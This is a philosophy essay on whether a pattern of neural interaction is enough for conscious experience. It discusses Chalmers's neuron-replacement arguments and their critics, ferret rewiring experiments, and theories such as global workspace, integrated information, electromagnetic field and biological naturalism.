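Russellian monists accept much of Chalmers's argument without putting qualia outside the physical world. They take from Russell's book the idea that physics describes what matter does but not what it is. An electron's charge, for instance, consists in how the electron attracts and repels other things. If everything in physics is like this, something must have an intrinsic nature that physics does not describe, because relations need things to stand in them. Russellian monists suggest that these intrinsic natures are experiences, or ingredients from which experiences arise. A pattern of neural interaction would then not constitute redness by itself, because the same pattern among things with different natures might have a different experiential character or none.

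This theory has a good answer to Kim's exclusion argument. If the intrinsic nature of matter produces the effects that physics describes, then qualia based on that nature do not have to compete with physical causes. The theory also explains why brain scans never reveal a quality such as redness, since instruments respond only to what things do.

Russellian monists still have to explain how the natures of countless particles combine to form one person's experience of a tomato. The brain uses the same few kinds of particle to see red, see green and smell the sea, so the natures of the particles alone cannot explain why these experiences differ. In the two-neuron circuit, the electrons in A are of the same kind as the electrons in B, so adding intrinsic natures does not distinguish 01 from 10. The difference has to come from how the particles are arranged, and a Russellian monist therefore needs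 a theory of arrangement almost as much as a structuralist does.

Structuralists can also deny that matter has hidden natures. James Ladyman and other radical structural realists hold that structure is fundamental and that we speak of separate things standing in relations only for convenience. Lyre describes a more moderate version in which things exist but have no nature beyond their relations. Loorits finds it much easier to believe that redness is made of unconscious associations than of elements whose nature nobody knows.

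But a structuralist who thinks only relations exist has to explain what makes a brain's structure physical rather than purely mathematical. Tegmark answered that nothing does, because every mathematical structure exists in the same way. A structuralist could instead draw on the reply to Newman and say that the relations in a brain are causal, while those in pure mathematics are not. But that makes causation something more than structure, so a Russellian monist can ask why the relations among neurons may have a nature of their own if the neurons may not.

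## Replacing neurons while keeping their pattern of interaction

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives the best-known argument that a pattern of interaction is enough for experience, although Chalmers denies that any account of structure could explain how red looks. He thought that cases such as Block's nation had led to a stand-off between opposing intuitions, so he imagined gradually replacing the parts of a conscious brain without changing how they affect one another.

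### Organisational invariance

Chalmers defines a functional organisation as an "abstract pattern of causal interaction between the components of a system". The table for neurons A and B specifies such an organisation, provided that each neuron in the table corresponds to a separate physical part.

According to the principle of organisational invariance, any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences. The two systems must be in corresponding states, since a sleeping twin does not share the experiences of the twin who is awake. The description of their organisation must also be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thought a description in terms of neurons would probably be enough. He called two systems that match in this way functional isomorphs.

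### Fading qualia

Suppose that a silicon isomorph of a person feels nothing because silicon is the wrong material. A surgeon could turn the person into a copy of that isomorph by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip. The first chip would take in electrical signals and ions from the neighbouring cells, compute what the neuron would have done, and release the right signals and chemicals. Once two neighbours were both chips, a digital connection could replace the chemistry between them. In the two-neuron circuit, a chip in place of A would have to release transmitter onto B only until B was replaced too, and the table would be true of the pair at every stage.

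Chalmers's first argument can be set out as follows:

1. Suppose that a functional isomorph of a conscious person could have no experience at all.
2. Then a series of systems leads from the person to the isomorph, each with one more neuron replaced and all with the same functional organisation.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience either vanishes at a single replacement or fades over many.
4. It would not vanish at a single replacement, because the laws of nature contain no such sudden jumps.
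5. If it faded, some system in the series would be conscious and rational but wrong about almost everything it was experiencing, because its judgements would not have changed.
6. Rational beings whose minds are working properly are not so badly wrong about their own experiences.
7. So the supposition is very probably false.

Chalmers called the system halfway through the replacement Joe and imagined him at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he sees only tepid pink and murky brown. He complains of a throbbing headache when he feels only a very mild twinge. When people fall asleep, their ability to tell things apart fades along with their experience, but Joe can still sort shades of red as well as anyone.

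Searle had suggested that someone in Joe's position might know what was happening. As the chips went in, the patient would want to cry out that they were going blind, but would hear their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replied that nothing in the patient's brain could hold the belief that they were going blind. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the chips, and Searle would hardly say that the chips hold the belief.

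The same method would replace neurons with people carrying radios. Some people could then take over the tasks of others, keeping written records, until one person did all the work with marks on paper. Chalmers accepted that this system would have experiences too, though the person doing the work would not share them. Anyone who fully accepts the argument must therefore say that a reader working through the book of Einstein's brain could produce an experience of red.

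### Dancing qualia

Fading qualia would show at most that the isomorph has some experience. It might still see blue where the person sees red, and the systems in between might see a range of purples without being wrong about how their experiences compare. Chalmers therefore added a second argument:

1. Suppose that a person sees red while their functional isomorph sees blue.
2. If the replacement is divided into ten stages, two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences.
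3. A surgeon could install the circuit that distinguishes those two systems in one person's head as a backup, with a switch between it and the original neurons.
4. Flipping the switch would change the person's experience.
5. The person would not notice, because every judgement and reaction would be the same as if nobody had touched the switch.
6. A rational person who is paying attention would notice such a change.
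7. So the supposition is very probably false.

The second step is arithmetic. If red and blue are 30 just-noticeable differences apart and the change from one to the other takes ten stages, at least one stage must cover three or more of those differences. Chalmers accepted that the argument does not apply to two shades of red that are only ten unnoticeable steps apart. He added that colour experience probably depends on a small area of the brain, in which case one flip could produce the whole change.

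He acknowledged other gaps in the argument. A circuit much slower than the original can't simply replace it, so the argument does not rule out that speed affects qualia. It also does not rule out an inversion of qualia at the edge of vision, where the person is not paying attention. He found both possibilities arbitrary.

### Enough by law

The arguments concern what can happen under the actual laws of nature. Chalmers allowed that an isomorph without experience might be possible in some broader sense, and he did not claim that experience consists in organisation. A law could link redness to a pattern of neural interaction without making them the same thing.

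The arguments also start from the observation that a person with a certain organisation is conscious. Even if it were logically impossible for isomorphs to differ, this would show only that if one is conscious, so is the other. It would not explain why any system with that organisation has to be conscious. Chalmers called his conclusion nonreductive functionalism and considered it compatible with some forms of dualism. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that even if dualism is true, the right computational organisation might be enough for consciousness because of a law linking the physical to the mental. If the replacement arguments succeed, they therefore show that an experience does not need neurons, but they leave open whether the pattern constitutes the experience.

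### Can anything else do a neuron's job?

The series of isomorphs requires chips that do everything a neuron does for its neighbours. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that a part's function limits what can perform it, and that neuroscientists keep finding more that neurons do. Neurons affect one another through nitric oxide, which diffuses through tissue instead of crossing a synapse. Cells called astrocytes also release substances that influence neurons. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also acts as a signal, so a cell's metabolism and its communication are hard to separate. A neuron also changes itself as it works, which alters how it responds later. A chip might simulate all this, but simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing.

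In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023), crediting Cao's influence, doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes sense. A process may take a millisecond longer in one system than in another, or two events may be slightly less synchronised. He concludes that systems are functionally similar only to some degree, and that small differences would accumulate as the surgeon replaced more neurons. Experience could then change slightly at first and substantially later.

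In the two-neuron circuit, a small difference in timing can change the outcome. The table assumes that both cells update together. Without a shared clock, if both cells were silent but about to fire, a chip in place of A that fired a millisecond early could silence B before B reached its threshold. The circuit would then settle at 10 instead of going to 11 and alternating. Such a chip would not have preserved the organisation, so the principle would not apply.

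Chalmers replies that neurons are noisy, so a brain never gives exactly the same result twice, and a replacement need only give a result that the brain could have given. Godfrey-Smith answers that the noise is part of how living systems work, and that comparing single operations misses effects that build up over time, because neurons are always changing.

He and Cao make a good case that nobody should assume silicon duplicates are possible. This does not refute organisational invariance, as Cao herself says, because the principle concerns only what is true of isomorphs if there are any. Chalmers likewise said that the principle would survive if silicon could not do a neuron's job. The problem for functionalists is that the principle might then apply only to brains, which would make it much less interesting.

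Small functional differences also don't remove the puzzle about Joe. Suppose he speaks a few milliseconds late and lifts his arm a little higher than before. If he still insists that the uniforms are bright red while he sees faint pink, he is just as wrong as a perfect duplicate would be. He would avoid this mistake only if the accumulated differences changed his judgements about colour as much as they changed his experience of it. Godfrey-Smith gives reasons to expect some change in Joe's behaviour, but not to expect his judgements to change that much.

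### What happens halfway

Another objection is that experience might vanish suddenly after all. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses an equation with which Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez tried to show how this could happen. H stands for the vividness of an experience, and L corresponds to the number of active neurons, on a scale that can go below zero:

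dH/dt = LH + H<sup>3</sup> − H<sup>5</sup>.

As L falls from 0 to −0.25, the vividness at which the system settles falls only from 1 to about 0.71. Any further decrease in L, however small, sends the settled vividness to 0. A single neuron could therefore make the difference between fairly vivid experience and none. Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. He adds that H still passes through every value between 0.71 and 0 on its way down, and we can't tell from the equation alone whether it does so quickly.

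His own solution is that there may be no fact about when experience ends. If a sculptor gradually replaces a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, it may be indeterminate halfway through whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but a bronze of anyone else never stands there. If an experience is essentially a pattern of activity in a brain, then halfway through the surgery it may be indeterminate whether the patient still has a brain, and therefore whether they still have that experience. They never have a different, fainter experience, so they are never conscious but wrong about what they feel.

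This works only if conscious activity is holistic, that is, if the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. Otherwise a surgeon could replace just the neurons for vision, leaving someone who has every experience except sight but is certain they can see. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, also find it hard to believe that it could be indeterminate whether someone is conscious. Mogensen answers that evolution led gradually from single cells to human beings, so a sharp boundary between our conscious and unconscious ancestors would also be hard to believe.

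He also answers those who think every boundary is sharp, even if nobody can find it. If someone writes the sentence "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing less hard each time, the writing fades, but the socks it describes stay just as yellow until the marks no longer form a sentence. Similarly, a brain state might deteriorate while still representing a bright red uniform, until it suddenly represented nothing.

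Either answer lets someone consistently hold that neurons are essential and that Joe isn't massively mistaken. But neither answer is evidence that neurons are essential, because a functionalist can accept everything Mogensen says about bronze and ink.

### Being wrong about one's own experience

Other critics accept that Joe could be as badly wrong as the fading argument implies. People with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind because of brain damage but insist that they can see. Chalmers replied that such patients are not fully rational, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. Mogensen reports Block's objection that this reply begs the question. Chalmers counts Joe as unimpaired because Joe functions exactly as the original person did. But if Joe's experience has faded, whatever normally keeps people's judgements in line with their experiences has failed in him, even though no test of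 his functioning could detect the failure.

Chalmers considers it an empirical fact that conscious beings who are rational and attentive can judge their own experiences fairly well. But people have observed this only in beings whose brains are made of neurons. Extending the rule to someone who is half silicon assumes that the change of material doesn't matter, which is what the argument is supposed to establish. The extension may still be reasonable, because scientists constantly apply rules to new cases, but it leaves the argument weaker than it first appears.

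The rule may also fail in ordinary brains. On Victor Lamme's theory, local activity at the back of the brain can be enough for a visual experience, even if the person cannot report it. If that is right, people's judgements about their experiences can fail to match those experiences even when their brains are working normally. Mogensen uses this to present Chalmers with a dilemma. Those who accept holism can use the statue to resist the fading argument, while those who reject holism because they agree with Lamme already have a reason to doubt that people judge their experiences accurately.

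Chalmers originally thought the dancing argument was the stronger of the two, because nobody should miss red turning to blue before their eyes, but he has since reversed that ranking. *Let's dance! The equivocation in Chalmers' dancing qualia argument* (1998) claims that the argument equivocates and that the gap this leaves cannot be closed. One possible weakness is that noticing a change requires comparing the present with a memory. If the silicon circuit also helps the person remember how the apple looked a moment ago, the remembered apple may now be blue too, and the two will seem to match. An opponent who says this has to accept that a person's memory of the last second can be completely wrong about how things looked, which is strange but not impossible.

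Chalmers also had a warning for anyone willing to accept that qualia could change unnoticed. Molecules in the brain are always moving and being replaced, so if qualia depended on such details, everyone's qualia might be changing all the time. This is a problem for a theory on which any physical detail could matter, but less of a problem for one that ties experience to something that persists as molecules are replaced, such as metabolism.

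### Lerchner's reply

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner extends his point about artificial hearts to chips that copy only a neuron's firing. He argues that a surgeon who replaces neurons with these chips removes the metabolic basis that qualia need, so the loss of qualia is not mysterious.

Cao objects that a chip that copies only the firing is not a functional duplicate if the missing chemistry affects how neighbouring neurons behave. This objection doesn't count against organisational invariance. If the chemistry has no effect on the organisation, claiming that the experience disappears without it merely denies the argument's conclusion. Lerchner can deny that conclusion, but he must then reject one of the premises, and he does not say which.

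Lerchner also doesn't explain the intermediate cases. Halfway through the surgery, about 43 billion of the patient's neurons would still have a normal metabolism. He could say that the patient's experience has faded and that the patient is wrong about it, or that the experience will disappear when some particular neuron is replaced. He could also borrow Mogensen's suggestion that there is no fact of the matter. Each is a possible reply to Chalmers, but we can't tell which one Lerchner would give from his statement that the basis has been removed. His main reason for expecting the experience to disappear is his argument that computation needs a mapmaker, so his reply can be no stronger than that argument.

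### Ferrets with rerouted vision

No surgeon has replaced a brain's neurons while keeping its connections. The nearest experiments did something like the reverse, keeping the cells in a piece of cortex but giving them new inputs. In the late 1980s, Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets. They destroyed areas that fibres from the eye would normally have grown into, and cut off the usual input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals for hearing. Fibres from the retina then grew into the auditory thalamus, which sent their signals to the auditory cortex.

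Cells in the auditory cortex of these ferrets came to respond to light. Auditory cortex normally contains a one-dimensional map of sound frequency, but theirs developed a two-dimensional map of the visual field. In 2000, Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur reported that the cells were also grouped by the angle of the lines they responded to most strongly, as in visual cortex. The arrangement was less orderly than in normal visual cortex, and the connections within the area were partway between the usual auditory and visual patterns.

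Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested how the ferrets responded to these signals, also in 2000. They had rerouted vision in only one hemisphere. They trained the animals to go to one spout after a sound and to another after a light presented to the normal hemisphere. Then they showed a light in a part of the visual field that only the rerouted pathway served. The ferrets responded as though they had seen a light, not heard a sound. They could also tell coarse stripes from finer ones through that pathway, though with lower acuity than through the normal one.

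If activity in auditory cortex produced experiences of sound just because of its location, the ferrets should have gone to the spout for sounds. The result counts against tying seeing to a particular region of cortex. It fits the idea that the pattern matters, since the rerouted cortex had developed something like the organisation of visual cortex. It also fits the idea that the important factor is the connection to the eye, or how the signals change when the animal moves. Susan Hurley and Alva Noë favoured an account of the last kind in 2003, and pointed out that cortex does not always adapt to its new input. After an amputation, for example, a touch on the face may feel like a touch on the missing hand.

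The ferrets' choice of spout is also weak evidence about what they experienced. The new light may have seemed unlike both the old lights and the sounds, but closer to the lights. Both kinds of cortex consist of living neurons with much the same chemistry, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chip could replace those neurons, and Lerchner and Chalmers could both have predicted the result.

### Reports after a real replacement

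A person who had the full operation could at least describe it afterwards. Chalmers predicted that after the switch to a silicon circuit he would report that the shade of red he saw had stayed the same, and would be even more convinced that organisation determines qualia. He admitted that this would not be proof, but thought the evidence would be hard to dispute.

In fact, his report would be no better as evidence than the button press in the replayed brain. Let S be the hypothesis that the experience stays the same, C the hypothesis that it changes or disappears, and R the report that nothing has changed. By Bayes' theorem, which describes how evidence should affect confidence,

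P(S | R) / P(C | R) = [P(S) / P(C)] × [P(R | S) / P(R | C)].

If the new circuit does everything the old one did, the patient will make the same report either way. P(R | S) and P(R | C) are then equal, so the last fraction is 1 and the report doesn't change the odds. The patient's sincerity makes no difference, because sincere judgements also come from the organisation the surgeon preserved.

A patient's report that colours had faded would not settle the matter either. An isomorph has to duplicate speech too, so the report would show that the new circuit had failed to do what the neurons did. That failure would still support Cao's and Godfrey-Smith's doubts about whether anything other than neurons can do it.

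## Which level of neural organisation could matter

Whether a chip can replace a neuron depends on which of the neuron's functions it must reproduce. Firing at the right moments might be enough, or the chip might also have to release nitric oxide, contribute to the brain's electric field and keep itself alive. People who agree that experience consists in a pattern of interaction can still disagree about how much physical detail the pattern includes.

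To find which level of neural organisation matters, we need the coarsest description that still determines what an experience is like. The most detailed description can't identify that level, because two brains that match in every ion also match in every spike. Matching ions would therefore guarantee matching experiences even if experience depended only on spikes. *From cacophony to hierarchy* calculates the probability that current language models are conscious. Its results range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending as much on which level of description the assessor trusted as on how they read the evidence. The paper presents this range to show how sensitive the answer is to assumptions, not as an estimate.

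| What might matter | What two systems could share | How they could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Information made globally available | All their outputs | One makes information available to memory, speech and planning, while the other looks up its answers |
| Neuron-level causal structure | The information they make available | In one, many units affect each other directly, while in the other a central processor updates them in turn |
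| Subcellular and chemical processes | Their connections and firing | One uses chemical transmitters, while the other uses electrical contacts that have the same effect on firing |
| Electromagnetic fields | Their firing and chemistry | In one, the cells line up so that their fields add together, while in the other the fields mostly cancel |
| Metabolism | Their firing and fields | One consists of cells that maintain themselves, while outside machinery repairs the other |

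The order from coarse to fine is only rough, because chemistry, fields and metabolism all affect one another.

### Information made globally available

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988, is the most abstract of these proposals. Many specialised brain processes run at once without the person being aware of them, and they compete for access to a central hub, which sends the winner's information to all of them. On this theory, someone consciously sees a tomato when information about it wins the competition and becomes available for speech, memory and planning. Anything with such a hub could do the same, whether or not it has neurons.

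This description may leave out too much to determine which experience occurs. Two people's hubs could both broadcast that the tomato is the colour of blood and not of grass, even if tomatoes looked to one person the way grass looks to the other. A workspace theorist could add an account of how the receiving processes compare colours, but then those comparisons, not the broadcasting, would determine how red looks.

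If Lamme is right that people can have visual experiences they cannot report, broadcasting isn't even necessary for experience. Experiments cannot easily decide between him and Baars, because people can report only what is available to speech. Researchers who rely on reports will therefore find available information wherever they find an experience, whether or not the experience consists in that availability. Workspace theorists reply that such availability is central to what people mean by "conscious" in practice. They may be right about the word, but that doesn't explain why the availability of information should involve an experience such as seeing red.

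### How a system's dynamics might fix the grain

Hoel's effective information, one of the measures of grain that Ma and Kanai discuss, can also compare descriptions of a system that changes over time. For such a system, it measures how much information the next state carries about the state that an experimenter set. Sometimes a coarser description scores higher than a finer one, which Hoel calls causal emergence.

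Suppose a system has four states, W, X, Y and Z. From W, X or Y, it moves at random to W, X or Y, with a probability of 1/3 for each. From Z, it always stays at Z. If the experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, all four states are equally likely at the next step, so the uncertainty about the next state is log<sub>2</sub> 4, or 2 bits. Knowing which state the experimenter set removes some of this uncertainty. After W, X or Y, log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits, remains, and after Z none does. The effective information is therefore

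2 − (3/4 × 1.58) ≈ 0.81 bits.

If we merge W, X and Y into a single state, M, then M always leads to M, and Z always leads to Z. If the experimenter sets each of these half of the time, the uncertainty about the next state is 1 bit, and knowing which state was set removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, which is higher than for the detailed description. Merging the states leaves out only the random movement among W, X and Y.

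Each of the four states of the circuit of neurons A and B leads to a different next state, which gives 2 bits. Describing the neurons only as "same" or "different" gives 1 bit, so the finer description scores higher.

These results don't depend on which description anyone prefers, but they don't show where experience is either. Suppose we change the four-state system so that W leads to X, X to Y and Y back to W. The finer description now scores 2 bits, while the coarser one still scores 1, so the grain with the most effective information has changed, although M still leads to M and Z to Z. If experience always occurred at that grain, replacing random movement with regular movement would move the experience to a different level. It might, but the calculation gives us no reason to think so. A light switch with two reliable positions also scores 1 bit, more than the original four-state system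 scored at its fine grain, and hardly anyone concludes from this that the switch feels anything. Effective information measures how well we could control a system at a given grain. To locate experience with it, we need a further premise connecting experience with causal power.

### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, supplies a premise of this kind by identifying an experience with a structure of causes and effects. *Qualia: The Geometry of Integrated Information* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2009) introduces the idea with a camera chip made of a million light sensors. Each sensor has two possible states, so the chip has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>. But the sensors don't affect one another, so cutting the chip into a million separate sensors wouldn't change the picture. The theory therefore requires integrated information, or Φ,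 which is roughly the information that a whole system's state carries about its earlier state beyond what its parts carry separately. Φ is calculated by dividing the system in the way that loses the least information.

Suppose both neurons in the two-neuron circuit are off now. Of the four possible previous states, only 11 leads to 00, so the present state gives 2 bits of information about the past. Taken separately, the neurons give none. A's present state depends only on B's previous state, so if we treat B's input as noise, A's state gives no information about its own past, and the same is true of B. Φ is therefore 2 bits under the 2009 definition.

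Two isolated cells that each switch themselves on and off also run through 00, 11, 00 and 11 if both start off. But each cell's current state shows its own previous state, so the parts account for both bits and Φ is 0. On this theory, the connected neurons, A and B, have a minimal experience, while the isolated pair has none as a whole, although both pairs fire in the same way.

Φ is meant to measure how much consciousness there is. To describe what an experience is like, Balduzzi and Tononi used a space with an axis for each state the system could have been in. Each point assigns a probability to every possible earlier state. For the two neurons, we start at the point that gives each of the four states a probability of 1/4. A is off now, so B must have been on, which leaves 01 and 11. B is off now, so A must have been on, which leaves 10 and 11. Both facts together leave only 11. The starting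 point and these three results make four points, and the arrows between them form a diamond, which is the circuit's quale. The redness of a tomato would be part of a far more complicated shape, and Balduzzi and Tononi held that we could not understand the redness without considering the whole shape.

The example also shows that the symmetry problem remains. Each of the circuit's four states produces a diamond of the same shape, though each diamond points to a different earlier state. If only the shape matters, all four states feel alike, even though 00 and 11 alternate while 01 and 10 never change.

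In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) presented a newer version of the theory that includes effects as well as causes. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) explain how the theory derives physical requirements from five features they think every experience has.

| Every experience | So the physical system must |
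|---|---|
| Exists for its own subject | Affect itself |
| Is this experience and no other | Specify a particular cause and effect |
| Is a unified whole | Do so as a whole, not as separate parts |
| Has definite contents | Consist of a definite set of units |
| Has structure | Contain parts whose causes and effects can overlap |

A quantity called φ<sub>s</sub> measures how far a system meets the first three requirements. The fourth leads to a rule for selecting the grain. A theorist compares φ<sub>s</sub> for every candidate set of units, over short and long time steps. The units may be as small as the model allows or may combine many small parts. Among overlapping candidates, only the one with the highest φ<sub>s</sub> is conscious. Larger units must also have causal power of their own, so the theorist can't combine parts arbitrarily to raise φ<sub>s</sub>.

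After finding the conscious system, the theorist works out its structure. Each group of units that has an irreducible cause and effect within the system contributes a distinction, and overlaps among these causes and effects are relations. The distinctions and relations together are the experience, and Φ is now the sum of their values. *From cacophony to hierarchy* compares two networks from the 2023 work, each with six on/off units. Signals mostly travel in one direction in the first network, which has a Φ of 0.48 ibits. The second is a lattice with many loops and has a Φ of 11,452 ibits. Ibits, or intrinsic bits, measure the information in a transition, weighted by the transition's probability.

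Marshall and colleagues claim that such a structure accounts for every property of an experience "with no additional ingredients". Integrated information theory is therefore an unusually explicit version of the view that a pattern constitutes qualia. According to the theory, the pattern can occur in any material, but it is the causal organisation of the physical parts, not of a program they run.

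Integrated information theory explains why people can lose the cerebellum without losing consciousness. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, but they form modules that interact little. The theory also led to a clinical measure, the perturbational complexity index. Researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure the complexity of the electrical response, which is higher in waking and dreaming than in anaesthesia and dreamless sleep. This is good evidence that consciousness accompanies activity that is varied and widely connected. But the index doesn't measure Φ, which nobody can calculate for a whole brain, and other theories can also explain why unconscious brains give simpler responses.

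The evidence gives even less support to the rule that selects one grain. A person's experience has definite contents, but that doesn't show that no smaller part of their brain has an experience of its own. The rule also implies that a group of neurons could lose its experience when a surgeon connected it to a larger group with a higher φ<sub>s</sub>, even if the new connections carried no signals. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that a simple grid of logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, which is consistent with his theory, but people who are sure that the grid feels nothing have a reason to reject the theory.

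### A computer that copies four units

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) uses the newer version of the theory to compare a small system with a computer that simulates it exactly. The system has four on/off units, P, Q, R and S, which form a single whole with a Φ of 391.25 ibits.

The computer has 117 units. Four of them, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the simulated state, and others store the rules for how the original system changes. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects one signal from several, uses the present state to look up the next state. A clock then lets the four units update. The computer takes eight of its own steps for each step of the original, but it goes through the same sequence of states as the original for as long as it runs.

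According to the theory, the two are nevertheless very different. The computer as a whole has a φ<sub>s</sub> of 0 and breaks up into 24 small systems, none with a Φ above 6. When the researchers replaced P, Q, R and S with four units that follow a different rule, the original's cause-effect structure changed substantially, while the computer's stayed simple and much the same. Treating groups of the computer's parts as single units did not remove the difference. The groups that met the theory's conditions did not match the simulated units, and signals still had to pass through a few central components.

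Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate a person's behaviour, and possibly their neurons, without having their experience. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch had already claimed this about a synapse-by-synapse simulation of a brain, according to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which discusses their view critically.

The calculation shows only what integrated information theory implies, so someone who rejects the theory can accept every number without concluding that the computer feels nothing. *From cacophony to hierarchy* also points out that the two systems match in behaviour but use different algorithms, so the result need not trouble a functionalist who thinks the algorithm matters. But on Chalmers's definition of implementation, the computer does seem to have the original's organisation, like the laptop that simulates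 two neurons. A functionalist therefore needs a stricter definition than his to say that the organisation differs.

Findlay and colleagues meet Kanai and Ma's challenge to identify a structure that the simulation lacks, namely direct causal connections among the units that hold the simulated state. This structure does not require carbon or cells. Marshall and colleagues plan to study neuromorphic computers, whose hardware imitates the parallel connections of a nervous system, because these might share more of the structure of the system being simulated.

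### Chemistry inside and between neurons

Many neuroscientists suspect that even a complete account of which neurons affect which others would leave out something essential. *From cacophony to hierarchy* calls Ned Block's 2025 version of this view the "meat hypothesis". Block distinguishes, as Lewis did, between a role and the state that fills it. In humans, certain roles and certain biological mechanisms occur together whenever someone is conscious, so observing humans cannot show whether consciousness depends on the roles, the mechanisms or both. People who emphasise roles will tend to attribute experience to sophisticated machines, while those who emphasise mechanisms will tend to attribute it to simple animals whose neurons work like ours.

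Block suggests that the important mechanism may be electrochemical. In most animals with nervous systems, a neuron carries an electrical pulse along its length and then releases a chemical transmitter into the fluid between cells. Comb jellies, which may belong to the earliest branch of the animal family tree, have an electrical nervous system during at least one stage of their lives, with chemical synapses only where it meets the outside world. Block notes that purely electrical systems have not led to animals that seem likely to be conscious, whereas electrochemical ones have. He doesn't claim that sodium or potassium is essential, since other ions might play the same role.

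This is suggestive, but the comparison is between a few branches of evolution that differ in many other ways. Chemical transmission may have helped animals evolve larger and more flexible nervous systems. If so, a functionalist would also expect electrochemical animals to be likelier candidates for consciousness. Electrochemical signalling also isn't enough by itself, because the cerebellum has the same kind of chemistry as the cortex but contributes little to consciousness. Block can accept this, because he suggests only that the mechanism may be necessary.

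*From cacophony to hierarchy* describes 2026 work by Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru, who argue that we can't separate neural computation from its material. Engineers design computers so that small changes in voltage don't affect how a program runs. In a brain, according to Milinkovic and Aru, ion channels, the branches of single neurons and rhythms across the whole cortex affect one another so strongly that a change at one scale alters the computation at all of them. Brains also use quantities that vary continuously, such as ion concentrations. Milinkovic and Aru call their view biological computationalism and conclude that, in a brain, the algorithm is the substrate.

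Such a connection between scales can change how the two-neuron circuit behaves. Suppose A is on, B is off, and A now uses up some of its transmitter every time it fires. According to the table, the circuit will stay at 10. But when A runs out of transmitter, it can no longer silence B, so B turns on and the circuit moves to 11. Two circuits with the same firing now can therefore behave differently later if one has more transmitter left, so a description of firing alone is not enough to predict what they will do.

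A functionalist can add the amount of transmitter to the description and otherwise keep the theory. Milinkovic and Aru would reply that in a real brain there is no level at which such additions stop. This empirical claim may be partly true, but neurons are noisy, so many molecular differences probably disappear before they affect anything else. A detail can also be necessary for predicting a neuron's firing without being necessary for an experience. Similarly, we need to know about a clock's battery to predict when the clock will stop, but telling the time doesn't consist in the battery's chemistry.

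Milinkovic and Aru also allow that a non-biological system with the same style of computation might be conscious. So although they reject the idea that a coarse pattern is enough, their view leaves room for a very detailed one. Some critics say neuroscientists have paid too much attention to spikes. Campero and colleagues similarly point out that this criticism might mean that neurochemistry itself is essential, or only that the right algorithm has to include more than spikes.

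### Electromagnetic fields

Ions moving across a membrane produce an electromagnetic field. When many neighbouring neurons are active together, their fields can combine into a larger one that spreads through the tissue. Johnjoe McFadden proposes that consciousness is the integrated information in this field, not in the separate neurons. The field can slightly change the voltage across nearby membranes and so affect when neurons fire. On his view, experience therefore influences neural activity and isn't merely a by-product of it. Susan Pockett goes further and identifies experiences with certain spatial patterns in the field itself.

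A field is an attractive candidate because it is continuous and can contain information from many neurons in one place. An experience of a tomato includes its colour, shape and position together, although separate neurons respond to these features. But a physical field extends well beyond any one brain area, and its continuity does not explain why only some brain activity is conscious. For example, the cerebellum also produces fields, yet its activity seems to contribute little to consciousness.

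The theory implies that two brains with identical firing could have different experiences because their neurons pointed in different directions. In 1951 Karl Lashley and colleagues tried to test an earlier field theory by placing gold foil on a monkey's visual cortex to disturb the flow of current. The monkey could still distinguish shapes. This counts against theories in which the large-scale shape of the field guides perception, although a defender could reply that the foil left the important parts of the field intact, or that the monkey's experience changed while its behaviour did not.

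Showing that a field can change an experience would not be enough to support the theory. A magnetic pulse over the visual cortex can make someone see a flash of light, but the pulse also makes neurons fire, so any theory based on firing would predict the flash. Similarly, the brain's own field weakly affects its neurons, so a complete account of firing may have to include the field, but this does not show that the field is what the person experiences.

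Patterns still matter even if McFadden or Pockett is right. Electromagnetic fields exist throughout nature, so being one cannot by itself make an experience one of red. Something about the field's pattern has to distinguish red from green. Field theorists therefore agree with structuralists that the pattern matters, but insist that it must be a pattern in a particular physical thing.

### Metabolism and life

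In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that experience depends on being alive, a view he calls biological naturalism. He allows that some living things may not be conscious, and he does not assume that life must be based on carbon. He does not rule out conscious machines, but he expects that they would have to be more like brains or living things than present computers are.

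Seth argues that computation in Turing's sense depends on the order of steps but not on how long they take. The two-neuron circuit performs the same computation whether a step lasts a millisecond or a year, so if timing matters to experience, this kind of computation isn't enough. He adds that brains may depend on continuous fields and freely diffusing transmitters, and that some biological functions, such as digestion and metabolism, require particular material properties. A digital computer can approximate many continuous processes but generally can't reproduce them exactly.

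These considerations show that functionalism need not be computational, but they don't yet show that life matters. A description of a pattern can include how long each step takes. Campero and colleagues say that including this would go against the letter of computational functionalism, though arguably not its spirit.

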